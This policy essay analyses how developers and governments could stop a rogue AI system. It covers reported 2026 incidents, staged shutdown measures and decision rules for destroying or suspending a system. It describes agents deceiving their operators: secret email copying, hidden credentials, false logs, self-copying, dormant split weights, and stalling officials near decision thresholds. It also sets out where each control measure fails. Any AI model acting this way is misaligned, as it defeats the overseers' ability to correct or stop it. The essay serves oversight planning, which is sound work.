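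Competition makes waiting more attractive, and OpenAI's own rules take competition into account. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself, but only if this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, it says so publicly, and it remains more protective than the other developer. OpenAI has also said that its pauses put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), and it wants other developers to accept common rules. Pauses are easier to accept when every company has to make them than when only the most careful company does.

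Liability can make a company more or less willing to stop its system. Stopping creates a dated record that the company thought the system might be dangerous, which a regulator or an injured customer could later use. But continuing after a documented warning looks worse in court, so a well-advised company might stop sooner. The greater danger is probably that staff avoid writing the warning down. A legislature could reduce that danger by treating a prompt stop as evidence of care.

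### The dismissals at OpenAI

An internal check also depends on employees willing to object. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR, whose staff helped investigate the July incident.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI's research leaders said that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described and that the company has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They gave no details, saying that employment matters are usually private.

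The researchers give a different account in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak says managers told him, though not in writing, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. He believes he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies leaking its intellectual property. Wang warned that remaining staff would conclude they could be next. In a letter to the company's safety bodies, the three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion with outside researchers.

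Outsiders cannot settle this without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation. The two accounts may overlap, since an employee can break an information policy while raising a legitimate concern. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and was finalising contracts with outside assessors. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) replies that the company would have said it agreed whatever it intended, though he accepts that it may have legal reasons for saying little.

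Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, an engineer who wants to tell an outside evaluator about a frightening log now has a reason to hesitate. The letter's most practical request was for written rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Such rules would also protect genuine secrets, because staff could no longer plausibly claim to have misunderstood.

### What to settle before the alarm

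A developer should always know which named person can order a stop, and who takes over if that person is asleep or unreachable. The person who can order a stop should preferably not be the one whose training run is at stake. The on-duty officer needs a short list of events that require a stop, and should not have to work out the agent's aim before ordering one. If an automatic stop fails, the officer should stop the system by hand and investigate the failure afterwards. That last rule alone might have saved two hours in September.

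The officer also needs advance permission to suspend a system without anyone's approval, and a promise that an honest false alarm will not count against them. This permission should cover only measures the company can reverse. Deleting weights should require more senior approval, and restarting a system should require a second person's agreement. Before OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July, a reviewer with no stake in the results might have asked why the agents had sought control of an internal service. On 29 September, OpenAI recommended that developers alert an on-call person and pause the affected run automatically, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Those guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not models already in use.

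Finally, the procedure should specify whom to tell and by when. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* reports that OpenAI now lets any employee flag a suspected incident, and aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. More complex cases can take longer, particularly if they involve third parties. That timetable is reasonable for a public report but far too slow for a company whose servers are under attack. The developer should have a separate duty to warn possible victims and a designated public authority within hours, even before it is sure that its own system is responsible.

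## The available measures, from throttling a model to electromagnetic attack

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), published in October by Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, arranges the United States' options for dealing with a rogue AI system in six steps: monitoring, voluntary disconnection, shutdown of the model, shutdown of the data centre, compelled disconnection from the network, and disconnection from the electricity grid. The paper mainly examines whether cutting the power would work, and puts that step last because it is the least precise and most costly.

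With each step, the decision also tends to pass to people who know less about the system. An engineer at the developer can see what an agent is doing, while a utility may know only how much electricity the building uses.

### What companies can do voluntarily

Every other measure depends on monitoring, though monitoring stops nothing by itself. It can be done by the developer or by the deployer, the business that puts the model to work. It does little harm apart from raising false alarms. It fails when the system conceals its activity or nobody watches closely enough, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026. Evidence sometimes appears before any damage is done. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes an event that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November, in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them.

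Throttling makes sense alongside monitoring, though it is not one of the six steps, because it gives people more time to see what an agent is doing and respond. Suppose an agent makes 600 requests a minute and the operator limits it to 6. Work that took the agent ten minutes now takes almost 17 hours, and a person can read the log as it grows. If the operator slows the whole model instead of one agent, every customer has to wait. Throttling also does little against an agent that can do its damage in a few requests. Copying a password, for example, may take only one.

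In voluntary disconnection, the developer or a cloud provider cuts the agent's network access or cancels its credentials. This can affect only one agent and the customer whose work it leaves half-finished. It fails if the agent holds credentials or accounts that nobody knows about, and Colgan and colleagues note that agents have already acquired and used some without their operators' knowledge.

Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a stand-down drill, in which the organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that it has stopped acting and can no longer reach any system. The drill should include groups of agents, because those in the July incident exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. An agent that has lost its password might get another from an agent that still has one, and testing agents one at a time would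 miss this. Even a good drill shows only that the organisation has closed the routes it knows about.

The developer can also shut down the whole model for every customer at once. *Safe fallback regulations for widely deployed AI* proposes that regulators require providers to keep a safer, weaker model ready to take over temporarily. A hospital that loses its main model would then get less accurate help with its scans instead of none. This would work only if the provider had enough chips ready and had tested the weaker model on the hospital's task, and if the weaker model did not share the fault that caused the alarm. A shutdown does not stop copies running on machines the developer does not control.

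The operator of a data centre can switch off the machines inside it. An operator that knows which machines the AI system is using can switch off only those and spare its other customers. Otherwise, everyone with equipment in the building may go offline. A shutdown fails if the operator refuses or cannot be reached, or if the AI system has compromised the operator's controls.

The mildest of Gruetzemacher's three classes of response includes everything up to the loss of a single data centre. He expects few incidents to require shutting down just two or three, because a system that has spread beyond one data centre has probably spread to many. Officials who find a second site should therefore prepare for a much larger operation.

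### An agent its developer cannot stop

Colgan and colleagues use a hypothetical case to show how several of these measures can fail together. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading developer's model and trains it further for commercial cyber operations. It runs the resulting agent on leased machines in a colocation data centre, which houses many companies' computers. The licence restricts what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the agent or the hardware.

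Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates more credentials under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list to cancel. It begins extracting payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than the defenders can respond. All the while it supplies the firm with false logs, and the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

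The developer has no way to shut the agent down, and the firm sees no reason to. That leaves the data centre operator, who could switch off the leased machines with little harm to anyone else. But the operator would be cutting off a paying customer whose logs show nothing wrong, on the word of outsiders, so it would be reasonable to wait for a court order. Heatmap News' *Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) points out that the order might take so long that the agent copies itself elsewhere first. A lease clause that let the operator suspend service at once when a named authority asked would remove much of the reason to wait.

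Colgan and colleagues deliberately chose a moderate case because they expect officials to override legal and organisational obstacles when civilisation is threatened. They think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify, when nobody can or will stop the software.

They give four reasons why the milder steps might fail. The developer may be unwilling to act, or unable to. The system may have turned the company's credentials and monitoring against it, or people may not agree in time that the system is out of control. If these were unrelated accidents, each with a 10% chance (an invented figure), all four would occur together in one incident in 10,000. But a capable system could cause all four by deceiving, persuading or coercing the people who would otherwise stop it. If one incident in 100 involved a system that did this,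 the four failures would coincide about 100 times as often. A long list of stop measures therefore protects much better against accidents than against a system that is trying to defeat them.

### Cutting the network

If the companies closest to the system do not act, a government can try to have its connections cut. It would have to compel the transit providers that carry traffic between networks, the exchanges where networks meet, and the operator of the building. Every other customer behind those connections would also go offline. However, the machines would stay powered, and the companies could restore service quickly if the alarm was false.

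This step works only if it is complete. If officials close four of a building's five connections, the agent can still use the fifth. Colgan and colleagues add that the legal authority for such orders is ill-suited, untested or both, a problem discussed in "Legal powers to order a shutdown". Even after a complete cut, the agent keeps running inside the building and can damage any equipment it can reach.

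### Finding the machines

A utility or grid operator can disconnect a building's electricity, on its own initiative or on a government's order, but it has to know which building the AI system is running in. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, so a system can run in smaller, more numerous and less visible places than training it would require. Even someone who knows where every giant training centre is may not know which rented hall the system is running in.

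The search may also be too slow. Colgan and colleagues concede that pulling the plug is unlikely to work against an agent that can set itself up elsewhere faster than officials can find it and issue an order. As in an epidemic, the outcome depends on how many new copies each copy starts before it is shut down. Suppose each copy starts another every five hours. If officials take twelve hours to find and disconnect a copy, it will already have started two more, and the number grows. If they take three hours, it will have started none, and the spread stops. Doubling the speed of a slow response can therefore fail to stop the spread, while a small gain in speed near the threshold can stop it.

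The figures are invented, and a large model spreads less easily than a virus because it needs many powerful chips wherever it runs. That need is a good reason to watch the supply of rentable chips closely during an incident, but it is less reassuring if the chips are abroad. Cutting the power in Virginia does not stop a copy in another country, and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, warns in NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help* that AI systems can run on computing power outside American jurisdiction.

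### Backup power

The batteries and generators that protect a data centre from a grid failure also keep it running when a government disconnects it from the grid. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept operating.

Accidents on the American grid have tested this several times. In July 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line led data centres to drop about 1,500 megawatts of demand at once, more than a large nuclear reactor produces. NS Energy's *NERC on data centres and grid voltage disturbances* explains that the customers' own equipment disconnected them, which the grid's operators had not expected. According to Power Magazine, about 1,260 megawatts stayed off the grid for hours. Equipment in the data centres counts voltage drops, and after three within a minute it typically switches the building to backup power until someone reconnects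 it to the grid by hand.

An event of similar size followed in February 2025. On 22 July 2026, PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, recorded its largest yet. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs its operating committee, complained that the data centres are too sensitive and disconnect too early. PJM would like them to stay on the grid during small disturbances. An official trying to stop an AI system has a different problem, because a data centre can keep computing after it leaves the grid.

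An agent may need only hours of backup power to copy itself, and some sites can run for longer than that. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that a small off-grid data centre in Virginia lost its gas turbines for 24 hours in July and ran on diesel generators. Cutting the network and the power together would work better than cutting either alone, because an agent that can't reach the outside world gains much less from another day of backup power.

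Some developers are also building data centres that rely mainly on their own power rather than the grid. Axios cites a risk-analysis firm, Occam Edge, that tracks 12 such projects, with about 10,600 megawatts of announced capacity. Not all of this capacity will arrive on time. In July, New Mexico's top land official rejected a pipeline that was to supply fuel cells at a 2,500-megawatt campus for Oracle, which may delay the project by years. But large-scale on-site generation already exists. *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* (Gaffney, 2026) describes dozens of temporary gas turbines powering the company's expansion. Ordering the utility to cut power to such a site would achieve little, so officials would have to turn to the operator or the fuel supplier.

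### What a power cut does to everyone else

Suddenly disconnecting a large data centre also disturbs the grid. Power stations keep producing the electricity it was using, so frequency and voltage rise. In a 2024 incident, the frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and took four minutes to settle, while voltage rose to about 7% above normal. *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a review by NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, warns operators to expect such losses as data centres multiply. Operators have long planned for losing a power station, but not for losing this much demand at once.

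These effects look manageable for a single site or a cluster. After the larger event of July 2026, PJM's control room reduced generation and brought the system back within its limits in nine minutes, compared with a standard of 30, according to the American Public Power Association. A planned disconnection should be easier, because the control room can reduce generation at the same moment. Disconnecting dozens of sites without warning could be harder to manage, and none of these events tested it.

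Cutting power to a whole region because nobody can locate the agent is far more costly. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that causing $100 billion of economic damage would take a blackout affecting about 100 million people for roughly a week, or about $1,000 per person. At that rate, two days without power for five million people would cost about $1.4 billion. This is a rough guide, because costs probably do not rise in proportion to a blackout's size and length, and a dollar figure does not capture the deaths of people who depend on electrical medical equipment. It still shows how much an official might save by spending another hour finding the right building, provided the system is not spreading in the meantime.

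### Automatic stops and deliberate escalation

Measures also differ in whether a person has to order them. For accidental loss of control, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, automatic stops that responders can quickly reset, like those that halt American stock trading when prices fall too fast. For an adversarial system, he recommends deliberate escalation. Responders move to harsher measures with approval from higher levels, and keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

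At first, nobody may know which kind of incident it is. An automatic stop is a reasonable start in both cases if it causes little disruption and can be reversed, and companies are moving toward automatic stops. Axios reports that OpenAI wants fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe problems. Gruetzemacher would generally not allow automatic shutdowns of power or other critical infrastructure, because a false alarm would do too much damage. He might make an exception for incidents in which people can no longer give the order themselves.

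Gruetzemacher borrows the idea of a ladder from nuclear strategy, in which a state uses each step to show resolve while leaving the other side a way out. He notes that for AI the steps serve more to keep the response proportionate and properly authorised. Escalating slowly is also risky, because an adversarial system may respond to the first cancelled password by starting to copy itself. Officials should therefore have the next two or three measures ready before ordering the first, and be willing to use several at once.

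### Measures with global reach

All of this assumes that the system is in a limited number of places. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, asks what the United States could do if the system were more widespread. He defines a rogue AI as a system responsible for a loss of control. He considers only the most extreme kind, which has spread or will soon spread around the world and threatens human well-being and the survival of the US government. He also assumes that somebody has already verified this.

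A RAND paper assesses three measures the United States might carry out alone and at short notice: electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and AI tools that would fight a rogue system.

#### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear weapon detonated in space produces an electromagnetic pulse that induces high voltages in wires and electronics on the ground. The aim would be to destroy the hardware a rogue AI depends on. At the standard peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would induce about 500 volts in a one-centimetre conductor, which could permanently damage small components attached to it.

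Buildings weaken the pulse. Metal siding with no windows reduces the field tenfold, which would leave about 50 volts in the same conductor. Masonry and concrete provide less shielding, but still a significant amount. Vermeer suspects that the materials and design of large computing facilities may shield them particularly well, so the attack might leave its main targets undamaged. It would be more likely to damage the electricity network. That could still cut the AI's power, but many data centres have generators, which most homes lack.

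An electromagnetic attack would also need many detonations, because each one covers a limited area. One detonation would produce more than 75% of the peak strength over roughly 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 detonations to achieve that strength across the contiguous United States (about 8 million square kilometres). Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Hitting a short list of known data centres would take far fewer, but officials who had such a list could cut the power to those sites instead, which would probably be enough.

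Vermeer sets out four assumptions that would all have to hold, which he thinks may be extremely unlikely. First, the pulse would have to do enough damage, which nobody can establish without setting one off. Second, the United States would need enough suitable weapons and the means to deliver them. Third, the attack would have to hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to keep fighting it, which is doubtful if the AI has shielded robots or backups. Fourth, other nuclear powers would have to refrain from retaliating. Without advance communication and a credible signal of intent, they could not tell the attack from a first strike, and even America's partners might respond in kind.

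#### A global internet shutdown

The purpose of shutting down the internet would be to keep the rogue AI from spreading further and its copies from coordinating. The internet has no central switch. It consists of roughly 200,000 separately managed networks, and their owners built it to keep working when parts of it fail.

One option is to disrupt the routing system, through which networks exchange information about where to send traffic. The United States would need to control nearly all the large backbone companies at once, and most of them are probably based in other countries. Halting them might also not be enough, because a capable AI might find routes through smaller networks.

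Vermeer thinks the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses might be an easier target. Twelve organisations run its root servers, nine based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But many other computers keep copies of the directory, so most lookups would keep working for about a day after the root servers were shut down. An AI could also store the numerical addresses and use them directly, whereas people need the names because they cannot remember the numbers. The measure could therefore hinder people more than the system it was supposed to stop.

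The most robust option is to disconnect the internet's physical links. The world has more than 1,500 internet exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the busiest would disrupt most traffic, but satellites, private cables and connections within countries would remain. Vermeer thinks a complete physical shutdown could not be done quickly enough to be useful. Gruetzemacher replies that a partial shutdown could still disrupt a rogue AI, though he accepts that it would probably continue to spread. They disagree more about the value of a delay than about the engineering.

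The delay would do serious damage because industrial control systems, finance, public safety, traffic control and military operations all depend on the internet. The people trying to end the emergency would also have to coordinate a worldwide search without it.

#### AI tools against the rogue system

Vermeer also considers two hypothetical kinds of AI tool. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up computing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. A "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete copies of the rogue system. These tools would do less damage to infrastructure than the other two measures. Of all these measures, only the hunter/killer is designed to eradicate the system wherever it has spread.

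Both tools would have to break into computers and keep running there. That seems less speculative since the July incident. The vermin would also have to adapt faster than the rogue AI could remove them. An embedded kill switch would help people clean up afterwards, but the rogue AI might discover it and use it first.

The main question about the hunter is whether it can be both effective and under control. A less restricted opponent may beat it if its makers limit what it may do, but removing the limits may cause a second loss of control. Vermeer suggests that its makers could make up for the limits by giving the hunter whole data centres of computing power, while the rogue AI has only the machines it has broken into. The hunter would lose this advantage if the rogue AI already controlled a large data centre. The July incident is also discouraging, because OpenAI's own agents took over one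 of its research clusters.

#### Why none of the three is reliable

Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not be effective against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide, because each rests on assumptions that would be hard to meet. He considers the AI tools relatively more promising but highly speculative. Combining measures might help, since a system that gets past one may not get past another. He suggests using AI tools before restricting the internet. If the internet were restricted first, an AI sent to hunt the rogue system could be unable to reach most of its targets.

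Vermeer's pessimistic conclusion covers only measures that one country could use alone, quickly and worldwide. He left out missile strikes on power or computing facilities and high-powered microwave weapons because they would be difficult to use on a global scale, and cutting power to particular data centres because it is local. If governments had agreed on a plan beforehand, each could act on its own territory at the same time, which he thinks could allow rapid responses with less collateral damage. His conclusion therefore supports making such plans early and preventing the emergency altogether.

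### Why containing a system does not eradicate it

Every version of the internet shutdown would at best contain the rogue AI. Copies that were already running would continue on their own machines, though they could not easily spread or coordinate. A power cut stops the copies it reaches, but the weights remain on disk, and someone or something can restart the copies when the electricity returns.

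Gruetzemacher warns that a system could leave dormant copies of itself by splitting its weights among thousands of household devices, along with a small program that monitors the news. When reports suggested that governments were lifting their restrictions, the program would reassemble the model, which would then have information about how the first attempt had failed. He admits that a model running this way would be very slow. The system would also need to have gained access to all those devices in advance. The scenario would be hard to carry out, but it shows why a week without signs of activity is weak evidence that a system has gone.

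A containment measure therefore has to last as long as the search for remaining copies, and its cost grows every day. At GovAI's rate, 100 million people without power would lose about $14 billion a day. Before ordering a two-day shutdown, officials should know what they would do if the search took longer. Gruetzemacher's surest alternative is to keep some containment in place indefinitely, for example by restoring power but leaving the networks disconnected until people have replaced them. He doubts that any government would do this unless the incident had already come close to threatening human survival. He also suggests using hunter/killer AI once other measures have contained the system, because those measures can cut off power or networks faster.

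### The measures compared

The speeds below are rough estimates of how soon each measure could begin to work, assuming responders have prepared it and know where the system is. "Reversibility" refers to whether the measure can be undone, not the harm people suffer in the meantime.

| Measure | Speed | Precision | Reversibility | Main point of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Continuous | One agent | Nothing to reverse | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching |
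| Throttling | Seconds to minutes | One agent, or all users of a model | Full | A few requests are enough to do the damage |
| Voluntary disconnection and credential revocation | Minutes | One agent or customer | Full | The agent has accounts nobody knows about |
| Shutdown of the model | Minutes to hours | All users of the model | Full, if the developer keeps the weights | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
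| Shutdown of the data centre | Minutes to hours, or longer if a court has to order it | One customer's machines, or the whole building | Mostly full, though running work may be lost | The operator refuses, cannot be reached or has lost control |
| Compelled network disconnection | Hours to days | Everyone behind the same connections | Full | One connection stays open |
| Grid disconnection | Hours to days, plus the time backup power lasts | One site at best, a region at worst | Mostly full, though running work may be lost | Generators keep the site running, or copies run abroad |
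| AI tools against the rogue system | Unknown, since nobody has built them | Potentially high | Doubtful, because the tools may spread or escape control | The tool is too weak to win or too free to control |
| Global internet shutdown | A day or more, and never complete | Almost everyone online | Slow, and partly irreversible if people destroy cables or equipment | The AI finds other routes, and running copies survive |
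| Electromagnetic pulse | Fast for one detonation, slower for many | Everything electronic over a vast area | None for destroyed equipment | Shielded hardware survives, or nuclear powers retaliate |

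## Weighing a measure that cannot be undone

Before ordering a destructive measure, officials have to compare a cost they are sure to incur with a loss that may never happen. Decision theory offers a simple starting rule, which is to act if

p × e × L > K

Here p is the probability that the threat is real, and L is the loss it would cause if nobody acted. The measure would prevent a share e of that loss and cause a loss K of its own, including harm to bystanders.

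### Comparing destruction with suspension

Suppose, with invented figures, that a loss of control would cost $500 billion. Destroying the system and the data centres it runs on would cost $30 billion and prevent 60% of the loss, saving $300 billion if the threat is real. Destruction is therefore worth its cost if the probability that the threat is real exceeds 10%. Suspending the system would cost $1 billion and prevent 50% of the loss, or $250 billion, so suspension is worth its cost if that probability exceeds only 0.4%.

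Officials who cannot agree on dollar figures might still agree on roughly how many times worse one error is than the other, and that ratio is enough to set the threshold. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a paper on allocating donated kidneys, uses the standard formula, in which the threshold is 1/(1 + β) if one error costs β times as much as the other. In the earlier example, destroying a harmless system wastes $30 billion and failing to destroy a dangerous one costs a net $270 billion, so β is 9 and the threshold is again one in ten.

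In the earlier example of a monitoring alarm, the probability that the threat was real was about 4.5% after the alarm alone and about 46% after an independent cross-check. At 4.5%, officials should suspend the system but not destroy it. At 46%, both measures are worth their cost, but suspension is still the better choice. Destruction costs $29 billion more than suspension and prevents another $50 billion of loss if the threat is real, so it is better only when the probability exceeds 58%. A minister who hears that destroying a system is justified should therefore ask whether the adviser compared it with suspension or only with doing nothing.

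Preparation lowers these thresholds because it lowers K, the cost of destruction. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders will be readier to order drastic measures if food supplies, medicines and electricity can survive them. If preparation halved K to $15 billion, the threshold would fall from 10% to 5%.

### What waiting is worth

Officials can often wait and learn more instead of deciding on the evidence they already hold. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) is the classic analysis of that choice. As Sunstein (2008) recounts in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Arrow and Fisher imagined authorities deciding whether to preserve a virgin redwood forest or open it to clear-cut logging. If the authorities preserve the forest this year, they can still log it next year, but they cannot undo the logging. If they do not yet know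 what the forest is worth, logging it also means they can no longer use what they would have learned by waiting, and they should count that loss against logging.

The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year. According to *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002), the two papers established that uncertainty and the prospect of learning favour delaying an irreversible, all-or-nothing step, even when waiting has disadvantages. Economists have since argued over whether this also holds for choices of degree, which here would include how far to throttle a model. Narain and colleagues think it usually does. An irreversible step therefore needs a stronger justification when better information is on its way, though waiting is not always the better choice.

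The reason is easiest to see with numbers. OECD's *Quasi-option value* has an example in which a forest is worth 320 if people preserve it and it turns out to be valuable, 60 if they preserve it and it does not, and 140 if they preserve it for one period and then develop it. Suppose the two outcomes are equally likely. Someone who commits at the start to preserving the forest for good can expect 190, and someone who commits to developing it later gets 140. Someone who waits to see which outcome occurs will preserve the valuable forest and develop the other one, for an average of 230. The opportunity to learn before choosing is therefore worth 40. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general form:

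value of waiting = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

A and B are the payoffs of the two later choices, and E is the average over possible outcomes. The result is never negative, because a person who learns the truth can still make the choice they would have made without it.

The value of waiting can be zero, however. Fisher points out that postponing a decision has value only because the decision maker expects to learn something. If a dangerous model would probably recognise a sealed test, waiting a day for the result has no value, because a pass would not change the official's decision.

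In an emergency, waiting also has a price. The system may spread or dig in while the inquiry runs, so a measure that would have prevented 60% of the loss today may prevent less tomorrow. Suppose that one day's inquiry would settle the facts. By waiting, officials avoid paying K if the alarm is false, which saves them K(1 − p) on average. If the threat is real, they lose L multiplied by the fall in e. Waiting is therefore better when

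K(1 − p) > p × L × (fall in e)

At a probability of 20%, the left side is $24 billion and each percentage point of the fall costs $1 billion, so officials can accept a fall of up to 24 points, from 60% to 36%. If the probability is 46%, they can accept a fall of only about 7 points, and if it is 90%, less than one. The limit shrinks because, as the threat becomes more likely to be real, the inquiry is less likely to save officials from a mistake and they stand to lose more by being late.

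Real inquiries often end without an answer. If this one had an even chance of settling the facts, and officials would destroy the system at the end of the day if it didn't settle them, the largest fall they could accept at 20% would halve from 24 points to 12.

### Using a suspension to buy time

Suspending a system makes waiting cheaper because a stopped system has much less opportunity to spread. In the same example, suppose a day's delay reduces the effectiveness of destruction from 60% to 50% if the system keeps running, but only to 58% if officials suspend it first. The table shows the average total cost of each course of action in billions of dollars, including any loss it fails to prevent.

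| Course of action | p = 4.5% | p = 20% | p = 46% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 22.5 | 100 | 230 | 450 |
| Destroy at once | 39 | 70 | 122 | 210 |
| Inquire for a day with the system running, then destroy it if the threat is real | 12.6 | 56 | 129 | 252 |
| Suspend and take no further action | 12.3 | 51 | 116 | 226 |
| Suspend, inquire for a day, then destroy if the threat is real | 11.8 | 49 | 111 | 217 |

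At 46%, destroying the system at once is better than leaving it running during the inquiry, but suspending it first and then holding the inquiry is best. Immediate destruction becomes the better choice only above about 73%, where the inquiry is so likely to confirm the threat that the loss from even a two-point fall outweighs the inquiry's likely benefit.

Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes this kind of precaution as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information arrives. Here the premium is the $1 billion cost of the suspension. It is worth paying only if someone investigates the system in the meantime, because otherwise customers lose money every day and officials get no closer to a decision. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper about companies adopting AI, similarly distinguishes a company that simply waits from one that pays for a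 small pilot to learn.

The same paper cites a warning from the management literature that waiting counts as an option only if there is a credible right to act later, a limit to what can be lost meanwhile, and a meaningful choice at the end. Officials should therefore check that they will still have the authority and the means to destroy the system tomorrow. They also need some reason to think that the suspension has reached most of the copies. OpenAI at first overlooked one version of its own research models after the July incident, and a gap like that could mean the real fall is much larger than the two points assumed.

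### When waiting cannot be reversed either

Arrow and Fisher's forest will still be standing at the end of the year if nobody logs it, but a suspect AI system may no longer be on the same server by morning. If it copies itself to machines abroad overnight, officials who waited in order to spare a data centre will also have lost an option, possibly one more valuable than the data centre.

Climate policy has the same difficulty. The OECD observes that postponing climate action avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. Sunstein concludes that "wait and learn" makes sense only when people lose very little by waiting, and that the choice depends on the likelihood and size of the losses on each side. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models when AI developers should pause to do safety research, also includes the danger people face while they learn. In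 that model, delaying the research is worthwhile only if the extra protection later outweighs both the protection given up earlier and the hazard during the pause.

Irreversibility is therefore not, in principle, a reason to prefer either side, and it doesn't make a loss important. Pulling a wisdom tooth, to use Sunstein's example, is irreversible but hardly calls for special precautions. Similarly, American courts require harm to be serious as well as irreparable before they grant a preliminary injunction. Wrecking one rack of rented chips is irreversible, but an insurer could pay for it, and officials should not hesitate over it as much as they would over wrecking a regional power grid.

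Time matters most in what Gruetzemacher calls the self-exfiltration window, a short phase in which a highly capable system has begun to operate independently but still depends on computers and networks that people can identify. A strike during the window could prevent most of the loss, but a later one might prevent very little. If e fell from 60% to 30% in a day and officials had no way to suspend the system, waiting for the inquiry would be the wrong choice at any probability above about 17%. The evidence is also likely to be thinnest during this window. The best practical answer is to have a fast suspension ready, because officials can justify one on thin evidence.

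### When nobody can estimate the loss

The rule also needs a figure for L, and nobody knows how much harm a severe loss of control would do. If human extinction counts as an infinite loss, any probability above zero would justify any measure, including detonating nuclear weapons in space on a one-in-a-billion suspicion.

One reply is that some measures could themselves cause a catastrophe. Suppose there is a 4.5% chance that the threat is real, and a measure would remove 60% of that risk, lowering the chance of catastrophe by 2.7 percentage points. If the measure also has a 3% chance of provoking a nuclear war, it makes catastrophe more likely overall. Even if officials treat the losses from both catastrophes as infinite, they can at least compare the probabilities.

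For less extreme measures, officials can use the rule to work out how large the loss L would have to be to justify acting. At 4.5%, destroying the system is worth its $30 billion cost only if the loss would exceed about $1.1 trillion. Advisers may be unable to say whether the loss would be $2 trillion or $20 trillion, but they don't need the exact figure if they can agree that it would be more than $1.1 trillion, as they might.

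A larger L does change the decision. At $10 trillion, destruction is better than doing nothing at any probability above 0.5%. Suspending first and inquiring for a day is still better at 4.5%, but immediate destruction becomes the best choice above about 13%, instead of 73%. The size of L is probably the most important disagreement for officials to bring into the open, because two advisers who accept the same evidence can reach opposite conclusions if one is imagining a very expensive cyberattack and the other the end of civilisation.

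Putting everything in dollars also obscures differences between kinds of loss. Sunstein identifies a second meaning of irreversible harm, the loss of something unique that people do not value in the way they value money, such as a species or a wilderness. Deaths in a blackout are also losses of this kind. Advisers can still use the rule to compare options, but they should report the expected deaths on each side separately so that ministers can see the tradeoff.

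### A system that takes advantage of delay

The calculation so far treats the AI system as a hazard that, like a forest fire, does not respond to how officials make decisions. But a capable system might work out how they decide and use that knowledge. If it knew that they would destroy it at a probability of 10%, it could try to keep the visible evidence just short of what would support that figure. It could also keep giving them reasons to wait one more day.

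Officials can lose by repeatedly agreeing to short delays, even if nobody is deliberately stalling them. Suppose that p is 20%, that each day of waiting lowers e by 5 points, and that investigators promise an answer tomorrow. Waiting a day saves $24 billion on average and costs $5 billion, so officials wait. The next day the investigators have no answer but make the same promise, and officials wait again for the same reason. After five days the delays have cost $25 billion on average, more than the $24 billion the inquiry was expected to save. After eleven days the measure would prevent only 5% of the loss, or $25 billion, and would no longer be worth its cost even if the threat were certain. Officials can avoid this by deciding, before the inquiry begins, when it must end and what they will do if it has produced no answer. They should also treat signs that somebody is tampering with the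 inquiry as evidence in their own right.

Gruetzemacher sees deterrence as another reason to be ready to act. A system would find a takeover harder to plan if people could credibly threaten to shut down what it depends on, and people are more likely to carry out a shutdown if society can survive it. Deterrence works only if the system weighs risks as a cautious planner would, and Gruetzemacher notes that a system expecting replacement soon may take significant risks. A threat of deletion could therefore push a hostile system to act before it is ready, or to hide better. Suspending the system but preserving its weights might provoke it less, since it would still have something to lose, but this is speculation about the motives of systems that nobody has yet encountered.

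### What false alarms do to the next response

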